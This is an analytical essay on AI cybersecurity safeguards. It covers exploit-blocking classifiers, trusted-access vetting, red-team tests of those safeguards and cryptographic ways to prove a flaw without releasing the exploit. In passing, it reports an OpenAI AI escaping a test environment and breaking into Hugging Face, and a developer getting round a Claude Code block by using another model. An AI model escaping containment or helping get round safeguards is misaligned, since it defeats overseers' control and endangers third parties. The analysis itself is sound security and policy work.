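The case for letting models write tests is strongest when people are repairing code they run themselves. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a developer describes asking Claude Code in November for easy security improvements to their own product. Claude Code found a flaw with a one-line fix, but a safeguard then stopped the work. The developer objected to waiting days for approval, handing over an identity document and giving up any exemption from data retention to protect a service they already controlled. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 then proved that the flaw existed and helped fix it and verify the fix.

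This is one angry account, and it's unclear which request triggered the safeguard. But if a service runs only on its owner's machines, a test carries little risk to anyone else, because the owner can patch every copy at once.

Anthropic's rules separate patching from testing, which Moussouris thinks should stay together. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), all users may look for vulnerabilities in their own source code and patch known issues, but safety classifiers may interrupt exploit validation. A small company that gets a model's help with a patch may therefore have to apply for permission to use the model to test it.

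Ownership is a less reliable guide when other people run the same code. The maintainer of a popular open-source program has every right to test a patch, but the test may also work as an attack on anyone who hasn't installed the patch. A model also can't easily tell who maintains the code, because anyone can copy an open-source project and ask for help fixing it, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5.

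The loop also gives little reason to write a finished exploit, because for many bugs a reproduction test can stop at a crash. Missing permission checks are an exception.

Anley's argument supports demonstrating more than a crash, since a crash may not show how much damage a flaw allows. But knowing the extent of the damage is most useful when a repair is expensive, when many other repairs are waiting, or when a vendor refuses to believe a report. A developer with a one-line fix can apply it without learning how bad the attack could have been.

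People who don't maintain the software have an even weaker claim, because they can't both fix the flaw and test the fix themselves. Some, such as administrators and independent researchers, have good reasons to ask, but an attacker can give the same reasons. Anthropic's current rules depend partly on whom the work is for. Vetted users may test their own organisation's systems or do independent bug-bounty research, but they need separate approval to do security work for a customer. Anthropic also reserves exploit development for approved organisations, so an independent researcher can get help validating a flaw but not building a full attack.

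## The case for blocking exploits by default and vetting users

Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve exploit development mainly for organisations they have vetted, partly because the same model has to serve everyone. Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable's safeguards let the company offer it to all users. Without those safeguards, a hospital's security team and criminals trying to break into the hospital would get the same help.

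AI models can give considerable help with writing exploits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes a test in which Mythos 5.1 had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. It succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic ran the test without safeguards and left out some of the defences that protect real Firefox users, so the result overstates the danger to them. Still, someone with unrestricted access to such a model may need little more than a crash to get an exploit.

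Wrongly blocking a test also does less lasting damage than giving an attacker an exploit. The blocked programmer loses time, but she can try another tool, apply for access or write the test herself. An attacker still has the exploit after his account is closed.

Companies also can't see most of what makes a request legitimate. Anthropic writes that for work that imitates an attack, the difference between legitimate and harmful use is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The text of a request seldom establishes either, since an attacker can imitate a defender's request. Vetting gives the company some of this information before the request arrives.

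A simple calculation shows how these reasons fit together. Suppose a fraction *p* of the people who send a certain request are attackers, answering an attacker adds harm *H*, and blocking a defender costs *C*. Blocking does less damage overall when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If giving an attacker an exploit does a thousand times as much harm as blocking a legitimate user's test, blocking is the better policy whenever attackers send more than about one in a thousand of these requests. So a company should block a request if one sender in a hundred is an attacker. But if it can identify a group of users in which only one in ten thousand is an attacker, it should answer the same request for them.

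These numbers are invented, but the disagreement between Moussouris and Anthropic is largely about the real ones. She thinks blocking exploits hinders defenders a great deal. *H* also includes only the harm an attacker couldn't have done with other tools. For the demonstration in the Amazon report, that harm was close to zero, if Anthropic's retest is right.

### Four categories and a safety margin

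After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published detailed rules for its cyber classifiers. Anthropic trains them to sort requests into four categories.

*Prohibited use* covers work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware, hiding from security software or sabotaging physical equipment. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly do some of this work, but blocks it because it could do so much harm and often appears in real attacks.

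*High-risk dual use* covers the parts of a security professional's normal work that imitate an attack. It includes penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission), bug-bounty work and exploit development. Anthropic expected to block the whole category on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to "known good actors".

*Low-risk dual use* leans toward defence. Examples are scanning publicly accessible systems and finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find. *Benign use* includes debugging, secure coding, log analysis, incident response, and fixing vulnerabilities that are simple or already identified.

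Besides high-risk requests, the classifiers block a large fraction of low-risk requests and some benign ones, which make up the safety margin. The company needs this margin because no classifier can separate the categories perfectly, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. A wider margin catches more attacks but also produces more false positives. When the safeguards stopped Hugging Face's team from analysing its attack logs, they were blocking work that Anthropic itself lists as benign.

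OpenAI accepts a similar trade-off. It conceded in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that no system can guarantee to prevent all misuse in cybersecurity without severely affecting defenders. It planned to combine safeguards, including training models to refuse clear abuse, monitoring how people use them and vetting some users.

Anthropic aims to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, but considers it beneficial for the model to find and fix the rest. Its rule on exploit development has no such exception. Anthropic blocks automatic exploit generation because attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or a patch. That is a good reason to block exploits that only a very capable model could write, but a weaker reason to block one that attackers could also get from a small, older model, as in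 the June dispute.

### Where a patch test falls

A test that triggers a repaired bug could fit more than one category. A programmer would call it debugging, or part of fixing a known vulnerability, and both are benign. But if the bug is a missing permission check, the test gains access its author shouldn't have, and Anthropic lists gaining access by exploitation as high-risk. Anthropic's examples for the four categories don't mention such tests.

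The September system card comes closer to a rule. In a passage about outside testing of Fable 5.1's safeguards, Anthropic mentions that its policy allows "fixes and their verification tests", as well as inputs that demonstrate a vulnerability. Together with the block on exploit generation, these remarks suggest that Fable 5.1 is allowed to write a test that stops at a crash but not one that continues to a working attack. They don't settle whether it may write a test for a missing permission check. They are also asides in a document of more than 200 pages, which few programmers will have read before asking for a test.

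If the classifiers followed this policy closely, Moussouris would have most of what she wants for ordinary memory bugs. But because of the safety margin, they can block a programmer's request even when the policy allows it. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider margin because the model was better at cyber work, and expected its safeguards to interrupt people more often than those of the less capable Opus 5.

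OpenAI's rules are more explicit about testing patches and, as written, more restrictive. Its trusted-access programme, Daybreak, has two levels, Blue and Red. OpenAI lists patching among the uses of its ordinary models, "patch validation" under Blue, and proof-of-concept exploit development under Red. An OpenAI page from earlier in 2026 also separated patch validation from exploit development. These are lists of intended uses, so an ordinary user may well get a simple reproduction test without applying, but OpenAI evidently expects a user whose request is refused to apply for Blue.

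### Fewer blocks since June

Anthropic has reduced the blocks on Fable several times, starting with biology. It launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues that the alternative was to delay the model's release for weeks or months, and that misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

By August Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology *fallbacks*, in which a less capable model answers instead, by about 85%. It most helps people with everyday questions about symptoms, lab results or coursework, and healthcare professionals doing clinical work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Anthropic admitted that Fable wasn't yet usable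 for professional biology research.

Anthropic gives live vaccines as an example of why it is hard to go further, because making one requires growing the pathogen it protects against. A laboratory that wants a live positive control has the same problem. Its request for help may look much like one from somebody who wants the pathogen as a weapon, and the difference is who is asking and what they will do with it.

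In cybersecurity, the main change came with Fable 5.1 on 1 September. It lets everyone search source code for vulnerabilities but still blocks exploit generation and the same search in compiled programs, the form in which most commercial software reaches users. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code for what they protect, while attackers often don't. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. It also gave an 85% figure for medical and biology questions, which probably repeats the August improvement, since Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's biology safeguards.

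Developers had complained a great deal about the interruptions. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. This gives Anthropic a commercial reason to narrow its safeguards, though it also has a safety reason to keep them.

Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, still blocks penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's early tests Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests and about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. Opus 4.8 still answers blocked cyber requests, and Opus 5 answers blocked biology ones.

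If both 60% cuts applied to the same sessions, only about a sixth of the original cyber blocks would remain. But the September figure covered only some users and the November figure was an average over several products, so the real total could be quite different. These percentages also don't show how many harmless requests the classifiers still block. Part of September's fall came from a decision to allow more work, rather than from a classifier getting better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

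Some evidence suggests that the remaining blocks work. Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities. Its testers never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, they got one with the help of a less capable model, though Anthropic expects such models could do about as well without Fable 5.1.

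### Who can get more access

OpenAI announced its plans for trusted access in December 2025. Its models' score on capture-the-flag exercises (practice hacking contests) had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. The company was still deciding which capabilities to restrict.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program originally had a single level, for its Opus and Sonnet models. In October 2026 the company divided the program into three levels and added Mythos. The table compares Anthropic's levels with OpenAI's, using each company's descriptions.

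| Level | Who can apply | Relevant work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public models | No application needed | Patching known flaws, finding flaws in one's own source code |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Checking whether vulnerabilities are real, incident response |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Exploit development, authorised penetration testing |
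| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure |
| OpenAI, ordinary models | No application needed | Secure code review, patching |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Patch validation, incident response |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Exploit validation and development |

Both companies thus separate checking a flaw or a patch from building an exploit, but neither explains what to do when the check requires the exploit. OpenAI has since made the boundary vaguer by removing exploit development from its description of Red, which it now says is for "advanced, authorized security assessments and controlled vulnerability research."

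Higher levels of access have stricter requirements. An individual applying for Anthropic's Defense Access needs a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must attest that its staff use multi-factor authentication and that it replaces its API keys, the codes that let its programs use the model, at least every seven days. For Red Team Access, it must also attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic, and provide evidence that it does red-team testing. Anthropic reviews every Specialized application together with the US government.

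The companies also differ in which models their programmes cover. Every level of Anthropic's programme includes Mythos 5.2, its strongest model for cyber work. At OpenAI, Blue access reduces refusals on older models such as GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has Red access. A maintainer with Blue access may therefore have to use an older model if Astra's safeguards block a patch test.

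Anthropic vets life-science professionals separately, through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives them access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser biology safeguards. Approval for cyber work doesn't change the biology safeguards, so a company that needs both has to apply twice.

### Small teams and foreign maintainers

Vetting favours organisations that already have documented credentials. A penetration-testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply evidence of recent work. A lone consultant with neither can't qualify, however skilled. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks but says reviews are taking longer because of demand.

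Anthropic has made its programme more open to individuals since Moussouris criticised it. Since October, an open-source maintainer can apply for Defense Access as an individual and use Mythos if approved. This access is enough for checking vulnerabilities, which is much of what a maintainer needs to do to test a patch. Anthropic will still turn away some eligible people by mistake, as it warned in July, but applicants can now try again after seven days.

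Another reply is to give people a powerful model's results without access to the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model toward an attack. A product that returns only a patch or a security alert gives that user much less to work with. Anthropic therefore put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, a service that scans an organisation's code, and created a $35 million fund of credits for groups that help secure open-source software.

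This helps people who lack a patch more than people who need to test one. For each flaw, Claude Security returns a description, confidence and severity ratings, and a suggested fix, which a person has to approve. The announcement doesn't mention a test that fails before the fix and passes after it. The service is limited to customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan, and the fund started with a few large grants, so a volunteer with one small project may get neither.

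Developers outside the United States face a further difficulty, because they can improve their security controls but can't change their country's laws. In deciding who may join, Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment, the risk that someone will divert the capabilities, and the risk that an authority could compel access. It names no countries, but China's rule on reporting flaws to the state seems like a law that could count against an applicant.

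The companies can reply that these risks are real and that a rejected maintainer can still use the public models. That is a reasonable answer when the maintainer needs a test that stops at a crash, which Anthropic's policy appears to allow everyone. The public models are less help to a maintainer whose program is missing a permission check. Companies can also withdraw public access, as Anthropic did in June when an American order aimed at foreigners led it to shut off Fable 5 for everyone.

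### Stolen and misused accounts

Vetting some users makes their accounts worth stealing. When Anthropic was still limiting Mythos Preview to selected organisations, Justin Beals, chief executive of the cybersecurity startup Strike Graph, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that organisations cleared to use such models "become high-value targets". Beals supported a controlled release but wanted continuous checks that the people with access were still following the rules.

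How much a thief would gain from a stolen account depends on the account's level. OpenAI built a benchmark of advanced security requests to measure how often its models refuse. SiliconANGLE reported in August that the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the Blue version 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model for Red, 95%. For such requests, a stolen Red account would be far more useful than a stolen Blue one, which would be little better than an ordinary account. Honest Blue users also seem to get little extra help with their hardest work.

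Both companies have responded by making accounts harder to steal. OpenAI requires individuals with Blue to sign in with a physical security key, and gave existing users until 1 October to get one. From 15 December, Anthropic will require even Defense users to use phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, and will no longer accept API keys from them. It also caps how many people can have access to the higher levels.

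None of this stops a vetted person from misusing their own account. Anthropic requires most participants to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse, and it can withdraw access. This partly meets Beals's demand for continuous checks. Anthropic's console also keeps an organisation's access off until certain settings, such as those for API keys, meet the rules. But for background checks and device control, Anthropic relies on what the organisation attests when it applies.

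## The case for proof that cannot be used as an attack

Vetting limits who can get an exploit, but some people would rather not hand one over at all. Several methods can show that a flaw or a fix is real without giving an attacker much help. They differ in how much they prove and whom the recipient has to trust.

### The EICAR test file

Software has surrogates too. The most common one for real malware is the EICAR test file, according to *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2018) from AMTSO, which sets standards for testing security software. The file is a harmless 68-byte DOS program that prints a message identifying it as a test. Most antivirus products react to it as if it were a virus, according to EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile*, but usually report it under a name that makes clear it is a test.

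Anyone can use the file to check their own computer. AMTSO's web page *Verify if your desktop security software detects drive-by downloads of malware* starts downloading it as soon as a visitor arrives. If the download succeeds, the visitor's protection is badly configured or falls short of good practice.

If a scanner blocks the EICAR test file, its owner knows that the scanner is installed and running, but not that it catches real malware. Scanners detect this file because their makers have agreed to, so a scanner that recognised only this file would pass the test.

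Patches have no equivalent, because each one must handle the specific input that used to break the program. A harmless substitute that never reaches the faulty code would pass on both the old and new versions. The closest equivalent is checking the program's version number, which shows an administrator that a patch is installed but not that it works.

### A harmless ending

A researcher can also carry out a real attack but end it with an action that does no damage. On 25 July 2026, three researchers at the security company Hacktron got into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, which gave them a way to reach the company's internal code. In *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), they explain that they proved this by using an employee's account to open a pull request, a proposed change that the code's owners can accept or reject. They did this rather than copy any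 code so that they wouldn't learn anything sensitive, and then stopped testing. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after their first report.

The pull request was strong evidence for OpenAI, which could see it in its own system. Everyone else has to rely mostly on the researchers' account, because OpenAI asked them to remove the link, though the company's $6,500 reward supports their story. The demonstration also didn't show how much further an attacker could have gone. The researchers thought the accounts might have given them access to Slack messages and emails, but they didn't test this. OpenAI didn't approve of everything they did, and pointed out that its bounty programme excluded the help forum where they had begun and that the reward didn't cover that part.

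Ending an exploit with a harmless step protects the system under test, but the code still isn't safe to share, because anyone who has it could replace that step with a harmful one. An AI model that writes a full exploit has done most of an attacker's work, even if the last step only adds a line to a log.

### Only the result comes out

Another option is to keep the exploit in a closed environment and release only the result. An AI company could let its model write an exploit on an isolated machine, run it against the old and patched versions of a user's program, and then delete the exploit. The user would learn whether the attack worked on each version, but would never see the exploit's code.

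A tool that finds vulnerabilities automatically needs a way to recognise a successful attack. *Antiproof* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of test. A *proof of vulnerability* shows that one piece of a program breaks a security rule when tested in isolation. It relies on an automatic check called an oracle, usually a tool that crashes the program when the program misuses memory. A *proof of exploitability* shows what an attacker could do to a realistic copy of the whole system, such as read a file or bypass a login.

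Crash-based oracles are simple to use, but they cover only some kinds of flaw, and an expert still has to judge whether an attacker could exploit the crash. To test for a missing permission check, someone has to build a realistic copy of the product and a way to detect whether the forbidden access succeeded. A user who is told only "pass" therefore needs to know which kind of test produced that result.

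The user also has to trust the test's operator to use the right version, report honestly and keep the exploit contained. Containment can fail, as it did when OpenAI's AI escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Honesty and competence are easier to check, because a user could occasionally submit the unpatched program labelled as patched and see whether the operator reports that the attack still works.

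Anthropic does something similar with the vulnerabilities its models find in open-source software. It pays six outside security firms to reproduce the bugs and judge whether they are real. By 2 November 2026, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them, according to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026). The public sees only the totals for most of these findings. Anthropic acknowledges that the firms can make mistakes. It had also reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, 3,225 of them without this review.

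Even a bare result can help an attacker. If anyone could submit any program, attackers could learn which ones were worth attacking. They might also locate the flaw by submitting many slightly different patches. A company offering such a service would need to limit the number of runs, or accept only code that users can show they maintain.

### Committing to an exploit before publishing it

A researcher who can't publish an exploit yet can still prove later that she had it. She uses a *cryptographic hash*, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and the smallest change to the file gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to recover the file from the string or to find two files that share one. The procedure, called a *commitment*, has four steps:

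1. The researcher saves the exploit as a file and computes its hash.
2. She publishes the hash and keeps the file secret.
3. She waits until the vendor has released a patch or a deadline has passed.
4. She publishes the file, and anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the one she published earlier.

If the two match, she had exactly that file when she published the hash.

Anthropic used commitments when it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company wanted to show how good the model was at finding vulnerabilities, but over 99% of those it had found were still unpatched. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published 15 hashes, eight for PoCs and seven for written reports. They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document no later than 135 days after telling the affected party. Anthropic does not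 appear to have done so in the post, though it may have released some of the documents elsewhere.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that an unopened commitment proves little, since the files "could be empty". A maintainer who has to decide now whether a bug is real or a patch works learns nothing from a hash. Publishing a hash does, however, make it harder for a company to change its story later.

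Anthropic has since put commitments into a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries by 2 November. Each entry is a hash of a document that describes one finding, including the steps to reproduce it. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the document doesn't contain the proof-of-concept exploit, only a separate hash of it. Anthropic can therefore publish the description and keep the exploit secret, and anyone who later obtains the exploit can check that it is the original. The reproduction steps may still be enough for a capable model to rebuild the exploit.

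The ledger has two weaknesses as evidence. First, the date beside each hash comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared, so outsiders need an independently saved copy of the ledger to get a reliable date. Second, if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, the hash stays but the public never sees the document. A less scrupulous company could commit to hundreds of guesses and reveal only the ones that turned out to be right, although readers can still count the withdrawn entries.

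Commitments also depend on someone opening them on time. In June, Garrity complained in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without being revealed, and that Anthropic's policy gave conflicting deadlines. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. Anthropic now publishes the original document with each finding it reveals, so readers can check those hashes themselves.

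Commitments work better when nobody needs the proof until later. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) considers bug hunts in which the organiser secretly plants a bug to encourage people to search, and commits to it in advance. If nobody finds the bug, the organiser can open the commitment to show that it was there from the start.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a *zero-knowledge proof*, a researcher can prove now that she has a working exploit, without ever showing it. A common illustration is a picture of a crowd in which one figure is hard to find. Someone who has found the figure can cover the picture with a much larger sheet of card, with a small hole placed over the figure. Onlookers then see the figure but can't tell where it is in the picture.

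To prove that she has a working exploit, a researcher starts with a checking program that anyone can read. It takes a secret input, runs the vulnerable software on it, and records whether something forbidden happened. She runs the program with her exploit as the input and records the machine's state after every step. Each state has to follow from the previous one according to the machine's rules, so the whole run can be written as a huge set of equations. She then uses cryptography to convince others that she knows numbers that satisfy all the equations, without revealing the numbers. If the checking program and the cryptography are sound, someone without a working exploit would have a negligible chance of doing this.

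*Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes how this could work for bug bounties on blockchains. The researcher would hide the transactions that took the funds but publish short summaries of the blockchain's state before and after the attack, which could show that the funds were gone.

The method takes a lot of computing power for ordinary software. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) proved that old versions of three real programs had vulnerabilities that were already public. One was Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read other people's passwords. The work used a machine with 128 processor cores.

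| Program | Steps in the run | Time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT, an image converter | 5,000 | 3 min 40 s | 845 MB |
| FFmpeg, a video tool | 79,000 | 1 h 22 min | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL | 1.3 million | 36 h 45 min | 460 GB |

The prover and verifier also had to exchange messages throughout, which suits a researcher trying to convince one vendor better than a researcher trying to convince the public. The proofs revealed the type of flaw and a limit on how many steps it took to trigger, and the OpenSSL proof also revealed which types of instruction the leak used. An attacker would learn which program to search and roughly what to look for.

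In principle, the same method could test a patch. The researcher would prove that one hidden input triggers the flaw in the old version but not in the new one. The *Cheesecloth* demonstrations cover only the vulnerable versions.

### Google's hidden quantum circuits

In March 2026 Google used a zero-knowledge proof for an unpublished attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much of the internet. The attack needs a far larger quantum computer than anyone has built. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimated that it would take fewer than half a million physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, which is nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. After some preparation, such a machine could break a key in about nine minutes.

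Google wanted people to believe the estimate and replace the cryptography in time. But publishing the obvious evidence, the quantum circuit, would have shown attackers the list of operations that carries out the attack. Babbush and Neven (2026) explain in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that a zero-knowledge proof let others verify the estimate without providing "a roadmap for bad actors".

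The proof covers one step of the attack, the addition of two points on the curve. For the smaller of its two circuits, Google proved that it needs at most 1,175 error-corrected qubits and 2.7 million of the most expensive operations, and that it gave the right answer on 9,024 test inputs. The inputs were generated from the circuit itself, so Google couldn't simply choose easy ones. If the circuit were wrong on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing every test would be at most

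0.99^9024 ≈ 2^−130

which is negligible. An error rate below 1% doesn't matter much, because it would make the attack fail at most 1% of the time.

Readers can work out from there how many operations the full attack needs. The attack repeats the step 28 times, and each repetition needs about 0.2 million further operations to look up values in a table. The total is (2.7 + 0.2) × 28, or about 81 million, which is within the 90 million Google announced. This part of the calculation was already standard in the field, so Google had no reason to hide it.

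Two weeks later, in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits published a forged proof that seemed to beat Google's. The company used bugs in Google's checking program to claim a circuit that needed none of the resource-intensive operations, though it had no such circuit. The bugs didn't affect Google's scientific claims, and Google fixed them. But the forgery had passed Google's original verification, so before the fix, nobody could have told from the proof alone whether Google's own circuits were real.

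Trail of Bits points out that a zero-knowledge proof changes what people have to trust but doesn't remove the need for trust. People no longer had to take the word of quantum computing experts, but they had to trust the checking program and the software it ran on. Google ran its checker on a *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, a general tool for proving that a program ran correctly. In *Arguzz*, Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis (2025) tested six of these machines and found 11 bugs in three of them. In November 2026, *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* reported 14 more bugs that could undermine proofs, all since patched.

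*Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) describes a forged withdrawal in September that cost the payment system Payy about $1.9 million. Payy's own part of the proof was correct, but the proof system underneath had a bug. According to the paper, a faulty compiler, the tool that translates source code for the machine, can also lead to a valid proof about a program the developer didn't write.

Google's secret lasted about two months. In *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), the French researcher André Schrottenloher published circuits with similar costs. Craig Gidney, who had found Google's improvement, congratulated him and explained that the main ideas were in Google's earlier papers. Gidney now thinks Google should have published openly. He argues in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that announcing a secret solution draws attention to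 the problem, makes a solution easier to find because people know one exists, and tells criminals whom to threaten. The announcement did draw attention, and *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes an open competition to improve the same kind of circuit.

Gidney's first two objections also apply to software bugs, since a proof that a named program has a flaw tells attackers where to search. But a software bug may need to stay secret only until users have a patch, and two months could be long enough. Replacing the cryptography in Bitcoin will take years. In both cases, the people who write the patch need the details, which a zero-knowledge proof is designed to hide. Such a proof is most useful for convincing everyone else, or a vendor that won't take a report seriously.

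### Proving that a kind of attack is impossible

All these methods except the EICAR file start with a real attack. A *formal proof*, which doesn't need one, is a mathematical argument that a program has a certain property for every input within stated limits, and a computer checks each step. It can rule out every attack of a certain kind, whereas a test shows only that one attack fails.

Such proofs have been rare because they take so much work. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* notes that people have used interactive proof tools to verify cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems, but that even experts find the work slow and error-prone. Verifying seL4, the core of one operating system, took 20 person-years. In May 2026, Yao's *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* still described verified code as too expensive for most production software.

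AI is greatly reducing the work that formal verification takes. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reports, for example, that test programs built from one of the libraries provably can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, if they run as a single thread on a RISC-V chip.

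Outside those limits, the proof guarantees nothing. A larger input might still cause a crash, and so might a program that uses the library differently from the test programs. A missing permission check causes no memory error, so this kind of proof would not detect it. To rule out that flaw, someone would have to state exactly who may open which file and prove that the program enforces that rule.

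For a memory bug, a maintainer could publish the patch with a proof instead of a reproduction test. Within its limits, the proof would cover the original attack and its variants, and it would contain no input for an attacker to copy. The maintainer would still need to check that the property being proved rules out the original bug. If that property can also be proved for the old version, it doesn't cover the bug, and the proof is no evidence that the patch works.

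Working on a proof can also reveal new vulnerabilities. Claude had to patch bugs in some of the 123 libraries before it could prove them safe, and users of the older versions are exposed to those bugs until they update.

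## How much a reproduction test proves about a fix

People who disagree about patch tests differ first on what developers lose when they can't run the attack. The usual security test runs the input that revealed the flaw and checks that it no longer works. A pass should be less reassuring the more often wrong patches also pass. Formal proofs could replace some of these tests, but few patches come with one.

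A calculation with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose half of all patches are correct. A correct patch always blocks the known trigger, and a wrong one blocks it 40% of the time. Out of 100 patches, all 50 correct ones pass and so do 20 wrong ones, so the chance that a passing patch is correct is

50 / (50 + 20) ≈ 71%

The test has raised confidence from 50% to 71%. Now suppose the developers also try variants of the attack, and only 10% of wrong patches block them all. Fifty correct patches and five wrong ones pass, and confidence in a passing patch rises to

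50 / (50 + 5) ≈ 91%

The extra confidence comes entirely from testing attacks that nobody had reported. Each of these variants works on unpatched machines, so stronger evidence about a patch can require more material that an attacker could use. A variant that gets past the patch is more dangerous still, because it also works on patched machines.

### Why one attack is not enough

*PoCo* (2025), a paper on exploits for blockchain programs, points out that a correct patch has to block every route to a flaw, while an exploit needs only one. *P2Patch* gives an example from plexus-utils, a library that many Java developers use to build programs. The library unpacks archives, and a malicious archive could write files outside the folder meant for them. The project's 2016 fix compared the file's location with the folder's name character by character, which stopped the reported attack but still counted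 a neighbouring folder as inside if its name began with the same characters. The project closed this gap more than nine years later. The original malicious archive fails against both fixes, so a test built on it gives the same result for each.

A patch can also block an attack by accident. Suppose an attack takes two steps and the flaw is in the second. A patch that disrupts the first step stops the attack but leaves the flaw in place. The attack still fails with the patch and succeeds without it, so testing both ways doesn't rule this out. *The History Is the Detector* reports that all 23 patches passed this two-way test, but cautions that the result doesn't measure whether they were correct.

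### How DARPA scored patches

The AI Cyber Challenge, the largest competition in automatic patching so far, had to deal with this problem. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025. Forty-two teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws without human help, and seven reached the final. The final's scored challenges contained 63 known vulnerabilities, most of which the organisers had planted in open-source projects.

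Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyse the results in a paper also titled *SoK*, like the survey of vulnerability repair. A system earned up to two points for a proof of vulnerability, an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave. It earned up to six for a patch, because a patch saves developers more work. Slow submissions earned as little as half of these points. If half of a team's submissions on a challenge were wrong, the team also lost about 6% of its points for that challenge. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's report, adds that teams earned a bonus for matching a proof to the right patch.

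According to *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025), a report on another finalist's system, a crash was enough to earn the two points, even without a working exploit.

In the semifinal, a team had to supply its own proof for each flaw it patched. This penalised systems that were good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them, so in the final the organisers tested each patch against the proofs from all the teams. This also made the test harder, since a patch now had to block inputs that its author might never have seen. Some systems repaired flaws without a proof. In one program that had the same mistake in five places, three systems repaired instances they had never triggered.

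The organisers still didn't rely on the automatic tests alone. They checked the submitted patches by hand after the competition, according to *PatchIsland* (2026).

### Passing patches that were wrong

In the invented example, 20 of the 70 passing patches are wrong, or 29%. Several groups have measured the real share by having people examine patches that had passed. Zhang and colleagues gave two general patching agents the competition's 63 flaws, along with inputs that triggered them. Members of Team Atlanta, which won the competition, repeated the exercise with newer models in *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026). In both studies, a patch had to compile, block the triggering input and pass the project's existing tests. *CodeMechanic* (2026) reports a similar review of patches from its own repair system.

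| Source | Repair system | Wrong among patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Code with a 2025 model | 38% (20 of 53) |
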